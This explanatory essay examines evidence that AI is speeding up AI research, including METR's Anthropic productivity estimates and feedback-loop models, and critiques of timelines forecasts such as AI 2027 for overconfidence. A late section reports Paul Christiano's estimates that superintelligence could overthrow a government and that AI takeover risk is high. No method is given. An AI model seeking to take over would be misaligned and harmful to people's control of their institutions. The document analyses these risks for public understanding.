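Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than two. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported for the Claude Mythos 5 model a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

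More formal surveys have problems too. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and the median answer was that it raised their output fourfold. The Decoder reports that the company thought the real figure was a bit lower. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and criticised its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

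An experiment should be more reliable, and METR's first one found the opposite of what most people expected. Using data from February to June 2025, it found that experienced open-source programmers took 20% longer over their tasks when they used AI tools. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trusted the data:

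- More and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed had probably gained less from it, so the experiment would understate the benefit.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered.
- Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could say reliably how long each task had taken.

The 20% slowdown is therefore a sound result about the tools of early 2025 and a poor guide to those of late 2026.

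Doing tasks faster is also different from doing more valuable work. With AI, someone might take ten minutes to build an interactive chart that would have taken two days by hand. But she would never have built the chart without AI, and it may be worth very little. So when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it asked how much more value they were creating with AI. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much, according to METR's *Featured Research* page, and METR gives reasons to doubt even those figures.

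The amount of code developers produce is easier to measure than its value. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the code's quality and wordiness haven't changed, the company's researchers are still more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. He gave this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

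One textbook formula calculates a researcher's output by raising the amount of code she writes to the power of the share of her time she spends coding, then multiplying by a similar term for her other work. If she spends half her time coding and writes eight times as much code, her output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If she spends a third of her time coding, the same increase in code doubles her output.

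The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. The opposite assumption is that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so someone who spent half her time on other work could at most double her output, however quickly AI wrote the code. She would also have little use for eight times as much code, so Kwa thinks the eightfold rise is evidence against so strict a bottleneck. A reader replied that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. This is a serious objection, because people tend to use more of something when it becomes easier to get, including on things that hardly matter.

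Amdahl's law can explain how a twelvefold gain for employees becomes only a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times faster and doesn't speed up the other 45%, all the work together gets done twice as fast. That 45% might be waiting for training runs, deciding what to try next or persuading colleagues. If AI then did its 55% instantly, the overall speedup would rise only from 2 to 2.2 times. With these invented shares, the company would gain much more by giving AI a larger part of the work than by speeding up the part it already has.

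AI's role in its own development does seem to be growing. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that grades each kind of research work from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Claude had reached that level for 26% of the measured work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached level 5 in any area. Anthropic assigns the grades itself and concedes that methods are not standardised. Even so, generous grading alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

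### Evidence from elsewhere

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to increases in computing power and its own investment.

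In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International calls Google DeepMind's chief, said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His statement and the October report can both be true. AI could be doing much of the work while ideas get harder to find, which would keep progress level when it would otherwise have slowed. The situation may also have changed in the few weeks between the two. But the October report deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes another measurement, because it was a measurement rather than a remark in an interview.

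Anthropic and Google DeepMind may not disagree about the underlying facts. They use different indexes, and a company that relies more on AI agents could benefit more from using them. But Google DeepMind's result is a reason not to assume that every leading laboratory has doubled its pace.

Several months earlier, in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had tested for acceleration across the field. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of capability. It then compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. This guards against the common error of choosing a flexible curve that fits past data closely but forecasts badly. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

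Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI capabilities was driven by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers who find a better method can speed up progress for a while whether or not AI helped them find it. The study is therefore good evidence that capabilities accelerated, but it provides little evidence about whether AI caused the acceleration.

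The evidence from the first months of 2026 was less clear. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend in METR's time horizon, but well within the margin of error. At an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%, it was on the trend or slightly below. For the later Mythos model, he estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours from its score on Anthropic's index. The longest task in METR's test took 30 hours, so the test could not have confirmed his estimate.

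None of these measures shows whether AI can carry out a research project alone. In 2026 Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, co-led a set of "shadow evaluations" in which researchers judged AI-written papers on questions from their own research and rejected them. Researchers may prefer the approach they would have taken, but they also know better than anyone what a good answer would need.

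This fits METR's findings better than it seems to. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. An AI assistant can double a team's pace without being able to write an acceptable paper. But an intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires more than an assistant, because people would still limit the pace as long as they had to choose the questions and reject bad answers.

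### A one-time step or the start of an explosion?

Suppose Anthropic did make two years of progress in the year after October 2025. The table shows three hypothetical ways this could have happened and what each would lead to. The figures are months of progress at the old rate, which was 6 months of progress every half-year.

| Half-year | Burst that fades | One-time step | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
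| Oct 2025 – Mar 2026 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Apr – Sep 2026 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| **Total after one year** | **24** | **24** | **24** |
| Oct 2026 – Mar 2027 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Apr – Sep 2027 | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| **Total after two years** | **36** | **48** | **71** |
| **Total after three years** | **48** | **72** | **163** |

In the last column, each half-year brings 1.4 times as much progress as the one before. All three columns show the same total after one year, but after three years the last column reaches more than thirteen years of progress at the old rate, compared with six for the step and four for the burst.

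In the accelerating column, the rate is about 1.7 times the old rate in the first half of that year and 2.3 times in the second. This difference is too small to measure well, because both figures lie inside METR's interval for the whole year, and an estimate for six months would be even less certain.

A doubling can also come from a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, a loop of strength 1 keeps progress accelerating without more people or chips. At a strength of 0.5, each gain in software leads to a further gain half its size, then one a quarter its size, and so on. Together, these further gains equal the original one, which doubles the total. If staff and chips keep growing steadily, software progress settles at twice the rate it would have without AI.

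| Strength of the loop | Software progress, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times as fast |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times as fast |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times as fast |
| 0.8 | 5 times as fast |
| 1 or more | keeps accelerating |

METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a loop of strength 0.4. The calculation is rough, because it treats all progress as software progress and assumes that the rate has settled. If growing computing power supplied a steady part of the total, software must have sped up by more than 1.7 times. And if the rate is still rising, the loop could be stronger. A loop of strength 1.2 would also pass through 1.7, and you couldn't tell from a single measurement that it would keep rising.

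The strength can also change, and it depends partly on r, the returns to research, which METR's report does not settle.

More readings of the same index would help most in telling the table's columns apart. They differ clearly in the half-year to March 2027, when Anthropic would make 6, 12 or 20 months of progress, depending on the column. Some early evidence counts against the burst. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the newer internal models don't fit this explanation. METR also thought these internal models made a lasting change more plausible, and because of them its estimate is 1.9 rather than the 1.7 in Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model.

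A rising rate of progress would still be ambiguous if Anthropic were hiring faster or buying many more chips for experiments. To show that a feedback loop was sustaining itself, METR or Anthropic would have to find that progress was accelerating by more than growth in staff and computing power could explain.

It would also help to know how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose one model makes research 50% faster. If the next model, after an equal gain on the index, makes it 50% faster again, the loop is as strong as before. If the next model adds only 15%, the loop is weakening, even though research is still getting faster. Staff polls cannot measure this, but a company could give some teams the new model a few weeks before others and compare the results.

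Comparing Claude's share of the work with the rate of progress would be a similar test. If Claude led 60% of Anthropic's research and the rate of progress barely changed, either the remaining 40% would be the bottleneck or Claude would be leading work that mattered less. If Google DeepMind's index also bent upwards as its AI took on more work, a peculiarity of Anthropic's baseline would be a much less likely explanation for the upward bend. Researchers could also repeat the shadow evaluations with each new generation of models. If the people who posed the questions accepted the AI-written papers, that would be evidence about work that benchmarks mostly miss.

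## When is a forecast overconfident?

"There is a 10% chance of superintelligence next year" is an extreme claim, because superintelligence would change almost everything and next year is very soon, but it is not a very confident one. The person making it thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive next year, and she wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't. "Superintelligence will certainly not arrive this century" describes a much more ordinary future but is far more confident, because it rules out superintelligence no matter what researchers discover in more than seventy years.

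A forecast is overconfident when its probabilities are closer to 0% or 100%, or its range of dates is narrower, than the evidence or the forecaster's record justifies. Forecasters need more evidence to give a high probability to a startling event than to an ordinary one, but they don't need much to give a startling event a probability of 5% or 10%.

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, holds startling views with modest confidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He leaves the remaining 25% for later dates, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

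### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for their other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make their forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

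The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards forecasters for being both calibrated and informative. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 30%.

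| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the true chance is p, the forecaster who said 90% has an expected score of 0.01p + 0.81(1 − p), or 0.81 − 0.80p. The forecaster who said 30% has an expected score of 0.49p + 0.09(1 − p), or 0.09 + 0.40p. The first score is lower, and therefore better, only if p is above 60%. At a true chance of 55%, the forecaster who said 30% can expect the better score, even though the event will probably happen.

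Two different forecasts have the same expected score only when the true chance, p, is halfway between them. A forecast's expected score is (forecast − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is the same for every forecast, so the forecast closer to p does better on average.

A single outcome can't settle which of two forecasters was closer to the true chance of an event. Suppose the first said 90% and the second said 30%. If the event happens, the first gets a much better score, but events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. An observer who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right should then put 75% on the first. If the event doesn't happen, she should put 12.5% on it. If the forecasters gave the same two forecasts on each of ten unrelated questions and nine of the ten events happened, the results would favour the first forecaster by about 2,800 to 1.

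AI milestones are usually related. Someone who gives each of ten advances a 90% chance of happening in 2027 could get all ten wrong because of a single chip shortage, so observers would learn little more from the ten misses than from one.

The Brier score also penalizes errors about small probabilities only lightly. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 10%, a forecaster who says 1% will on average score only 0.008 worse than one who says 10%, although anyone planning for the catastrophe would treat the two numbers very differently. A logarithmic score penalizes this error more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens.

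In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced a debate on 27 November between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, whose estimates of the returns to research appeared earlier. They discussed how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 60%, he has the better expected score only if the true chance is above 40%. By 2029 one of them will have the better score on this question, but with these figures the result will favour Kokotajlo by only three to one if the event happens, and Erdil by only two to one if it doesn't. Both thought that their estimates were not hugely different and that either one called for a serious plan.

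### How AI 2027 got its date

The AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it as follows. Coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", defined as one as productive as a leading company's coders would be if all of them were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.

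Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic made the main forecasts. The simpler of their two methods had six steps:

1. Start from METR's time horizon for 80% success, which was about 15 minutes.
2. Guess what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time, and Lifland chose ten years.
3. Guess that the horizon will double in about 4.5 months at first. Give roughly a 40% chance to steady doubling, and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
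4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Shorten the wait to allow for the help that AI will give researchers along the way.
6. Repeat the calculation many times, drawing most of the values at random from a range, to get a spread of dates.

The table shows what step 3 implies for each threshold, before the adjustments in steps 4 and 5.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
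|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is eighty times Jurkovic's. This adds more than two years to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. The forecast therefore depends more on the choice of curve than on this large disagreement about what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

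The forecasters preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It started from the date when they expected AI to match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. They then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold and added guesses for how long AI would take to overcome its remaining weaknesses, such as difficulty with large and complicated software. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the others did.

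### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model after reading its code. The most important objection was to the faster-than-exponential curve.

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for all the doublings is a geometric series:

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

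The first n doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is less than 60 for every n. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 60 months, whatever its starting level.

Starting from 15 minutes, this curve reaches ten working years in about 49 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is sixty billion times shorter, it takes just under 60 months. The lower start adds about 11 months, whereas it would add about 18 years if the length doubled steadily every six months. When somebody ran the forecast's actual code with a start of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

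The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With 5%, the curve reaches infinity after 120 months, and with 15%, after 40. The original model used exactly 10% for every curve of this kind. Titotal thought the forecasters had given little reason for the number, and found that one of their arguments, about companies releasing models sooner after training, implied slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

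Titotal also objected that data did little to determine the dates. The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, which gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027 for matching the best people. The simulation instead used Lifland and Jurkovic's own ranges, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed his judgement, which is legitimate, but readers could easily have thought the dates came from the data.

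The formula for AI's help with research had a similar weakness. When titotal ran it backwards from 2024, the speed of algorithmic research in 2022 came out at about 0.6 of its 2024 level. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made this work only 3% to 30% faster.

The third objection was to the model's form. METR had published only 11 data points. Titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them and could hardly tell the fits apart, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six defensible curves, without endorsing any.

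| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster-than-exponential curve, with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Growth continues at its 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
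| Growth stops at ten hours | never | never |

A simulation that draws its values at random produces a range of dates, but that range leaves out the chance that the modelers chose the wrong kinds of curve. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of a superhuman coder by 2030, and its user thinks there is an even chance that the model has the right form. If she would put the chance at 20% if the form were wrong, her overall forecast should be 40%. Titotal called the wide spreads in AI 2027's graphs "severe underestimates" of the real uncertainty.

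### The replies

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the mistakes the critique had found and promised to fix most of them. They maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, which is a much weaker claim than the scenario's title suggests. Titotal's objections do little to weaken that claim, since three of the six curves reach at least one forecaster's threshold by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo told readers on the AI Futures Project's blog that when the scenario came out, his median had been 2028 and Lifland's the early 2030s.

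Kokotajlo also defended the faster-than-exponential curve with a simple model of how people and AI get better results by spending longer on a task. Suppose an AI starts a task 10 points ahead of a person because it knows more. The person gains 2 points an hour and the AI gains 1, so the person catches up after 10 hours, which is the AI's time horizon. If developers raise the AI's rate to 1.5 points, the horizon becomes 20 hours. At 1.9 points it is 100 hours, and at 2 points the person never catches up. Steady improvement in the AI would therefore lengthen its time horizon faster and faster until it became infinite.

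One reader, a physicist, objected that every real system is finite, and that an AI would be superhuman long before its horizon became infinite. Kokotajlo accepted that a steady exponential with a lower threshold was a reasonable alternative. His picture gives good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but no reason to think that the bend had begun by 2025 or that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

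In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the substance of the critique but thought titotal demanded too close a fit to past data. He agreed that essentially all the model's values should have been uncertain, and added that most people who forecast AI are far more certain than they should be. But he pointed out that the extra uncertainty means a superhuman coder could come earlier as well as later. He also noted that the forecasters had used a mixture of curves to represent some of their uncertainty.

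He was less troubled by the infinite time horizon, since a model of a singularity can be expected to give nonsense at the singularity. He conceded that the 15-nanosecond test showed a real fault, but said it didn't matter for a forecast that started at 15 minutes. Starting at 15 minutes does avoid the absurd result, but the forecast date still depends mostly on two guesses, the length of the first doubling and the 10%.

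Mowshowitz and Lifland both asked what people should use instead. Titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty and declined to offer another model. Mowshowitz answered that people have to make decisions anyway, and that a probability with reasons helps them. This justifies publishing a rough model, but the width of its output doesn't fully measure what its authors don't know.

### Later, then earlier

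The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times. The milestones differ, so the rows below are not strictly comparable. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher comes later in the project's model because it must also choose research directions as well as the best people do.

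| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| First update of 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Second update of 2026 | Automated Coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland had already changed the original model by June 2025. He let the 10% vary, and the median for a superhuman coder in his preferred version moved to 2030. The AI Futures Project then built a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). With its values set to their medians, it gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder. The old model had given January 2027 with the faster-than-exponential curve, or September 2028 with steady growth.

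About two of the five years between the January 2027 and December 2031 forecasts came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone. The old model's authors hadn't noticed that it assumed software progress never got harder, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI would speed up research. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year. Another year came from accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and the last from new estimates of other values. The authors wrote that these improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

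The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the date the old one had treated as even odds.

The new model's forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the growth curve. Kokotajlo calculated that with steady exponential growth, his date for an Automated Coder would be 2034, five years later than his forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) compares the project's model, which has 33 adjustable values, with an alternative that has eight. It points out that changing only the value for how quickly doublings get easier could move the project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

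In early 2026 the forecast dates began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a new version of METR's time horizon test and strong results from recent models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, that change of judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

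For the second update of 2026, the forecasters added two methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version of the coding method, Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would then take about 21 months to rise from 1 to 19. But he thought the current speed-up could be as low as 1.04, in which case it would take about 44 months to reach 20.

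Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because all the methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen each method's inputs himself, and the project admitted that its forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. A colleague thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

The largest jump came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post by Mowshowitz. All the project's forecasters now expected one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

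### How wide should the ranges have been?

People should change their forecasts when they get new evidence, but a calibrated forecaster can't expect to make large changes often. Suppose she gives an event a 10% chance today. If she thought there was a 30% chance that she would raise her forecast to at least 50% next year, her expected forecast for next year would be at least 15%, so her forecast today should be at least 15% too. For the same reason, a calibrated forecaster will raise a 10% forecast to 50% no more than one time in five.

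In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027. Eleven months later, he expected a harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. Such a large change should be uncommon, but his December range was wide, with a 90th percentile of 2085. His earlier forecast had allowed for such early arrival, so the change is weak evidence that he had been overconfident.

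Kokotajlo expected progress on benchmarks to slow down and gave only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that followed. A calibrated forecaster who gives a 4% chance to each of twenty-five events should expect one of them to happen, so this single miss is little evidence of overconfidence.

The 2025 correction is stronger evidence of overconfidence, because most of it came from mistakes the forecasters found in their original model, not from news about AI. The model's range could not have accounted for those mistakes. Lifland's personal median in the old forecast was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he wanted to allow for errors he hadn't found. He later said he was glad he had made that allowance.

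AI 2027 reached its date with a bug and an assumption that had gone unnoticed. That would still be true if a Superhuman AI Researcher did arrive in 2027 and many people said the forecast had been right all along.

The November forecasts may be fragile too. METR's report was the biggest single influence on them, and its own range for the speed-up was wide. If one report can move a median by three years, the next might move it back. The 35% to 65% chances for white-collar work allow for that possibility more than Kokotajlo's statement that it "seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but also thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier.

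People who expected little change also made mistakes. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2. Greenblatt may still prove nearly right, because METR's range extends down to 1.3. But a forecaster who was sure of Greenblatt's range would have been as overconfident as one who was sure of an intelligence explosion.

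### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He has long been known for expecting gradual change, and the AI Futures Project cites his essay "Takeoff speeds" as an example of the case for a slow takeoff. In a 2023 interview, he gave powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

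By November 2026 Paul Christiano had become much more alarmed. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that he saw a one in three chance that, if nobody slowed down, there would be superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that the danger over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In a series of lectures that month, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thought the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

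These are among the most extreme forecasts from any prominent researcher, but Christiano does not sound certain. He gives superintelligence within a year a one-in-three chance, which means he thinks it is unlikely even if development continues at full speed. He also said that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events for calculating the risk of a takeover, and that any number, including his own, is a subjective opinion.

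Christiano's change of mind does not by itself show poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster who says 15% can later raise that estimate to a third or more as often as 45% of the time. Christiano admits that his most obvious mistake has been expecting progress to be slower than it was, and he says this was already clear a year earlier. Repeated corrections in the same direction would be much better evidence of miscalibration than one large correction.

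Many people will take his warning more seriously because he used to expect slower progress. That is somewhat reasonable, since someone with that record probably wasn't looking for an excuse to predict an explosion. But his forecast and the AI Futures Project's are not independent, because both changed after the same METR report. He also cites AI's recent performance in mathematics and computer science research, which anyone can check without access to Anthropic's records.

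The next year will test Christiano's one-in-three forecast only weakly. The forecast is conditional on companies and governments not slowing down substantially, so nobody can score it if they do. If they don't and there is still no superintelligence by November 2027, he will have a Brier score of 0.11, against 0.001 for someone who had said 3%. That result would favour the 3% forecast by only about 1.5 to 1, whereas the arrival of superintelligence would favour Christiano's by 11 to 1.

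## How do measured forecasts express uncertainty?

Christiano's one-in-three estimate is a personal judgement. Other forecasters derive a probability distribution over dates from evidence that outsiders can inspect, such as survey answers, bets, trends in computing power or test results.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Grace and colleagues ran its 2023 round. Some respondents give years for three fixed probabilities, and others probabilities for three fixed years. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This curve starts at zero today, can rise to a single peak and trails off slowly into later decades. They then average the curves date by date. If three people put the chance by 2045 at 90%, 60% and 12%, the combined forecast for 2045 is 54%.

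In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. People usually quote only the second date, which leaves out that researchers as a group thought a very early arrival was possible. The method also relies on a gamma curve, which always approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent the view that machines may never get there.

The first round, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. It went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) adds a 2019 survey about a slightly easier milestone, machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. The newest round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem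 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports them.

| Survey taken | Date with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, which found that people tended to expect AI in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they made the prediction. The surveys don't fit that pattern well. If researchers had kept predicting AI 45 years away, their 2024 forecast would have been 2069.

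Part of any change between survey rounds in the table can come from who answers. The 2019 survey asked some of the 2016 respondents again, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, while newly contacted researchers said 2060. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), which reports a still earlier poll, gave a median of 2040–2050, about the same as researchers' latest forecasts. The results are not directly comparable, because that poll asked a different group about a lower bar, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

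The wording of the question affects the forecast even more. Asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, researchers gave 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The gap between the occupation and task dates has shrunk from about 104 years to 56, but it is still more than four times the largest change in the task date between rounds. Sarma and colleagues add that presenting the same milestone differently can move the date by 10 to 15 years. The distribution for either question leaves out these effects of wording, so someone who treats both questions as measuring the same thing should have a much wider forecast than either one gives.

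The sample has problems too. According to Portfolio.hu, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round, got a 10% response and analysed 1,580 replies. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. The best defence of the surveys is that a constant bias doesn't distort the trend between rounds. Even if the 2042 date is unreliable, researchers have clearly moved their forecasts earlier.

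Surveys also lag behind AI progress. In December 2024, when researchers filled in the latest questionnaire, the best AI model could do software tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. By November 2026, the best model could do tasks that take about a working week, or sixty times as long.

### Panels, crowds and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids much of that delay by questioning the same people every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026, the panel forecast AGI under these conditions:

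- A commercially available system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.
- More than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, experts expect it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047.

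A headline that experts expect AGI "by 2050" leaves out the condition attached to that forecast. Multiplying the forecast probabilities by the 80% chance that the condition is met gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds is about 2057, seven years later than the headline suggests. That is a large difference, though the calculation is rough because medians from separate questions don't have to multiply neatly.

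*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. For example, if each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of ten years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of ten years, the combined standard deviation is √(100 + 100), or about 14 years, because variances add. A chart of only the central dates would show a standard deviation of ten years because it leaves out each expert's own uncertainty.

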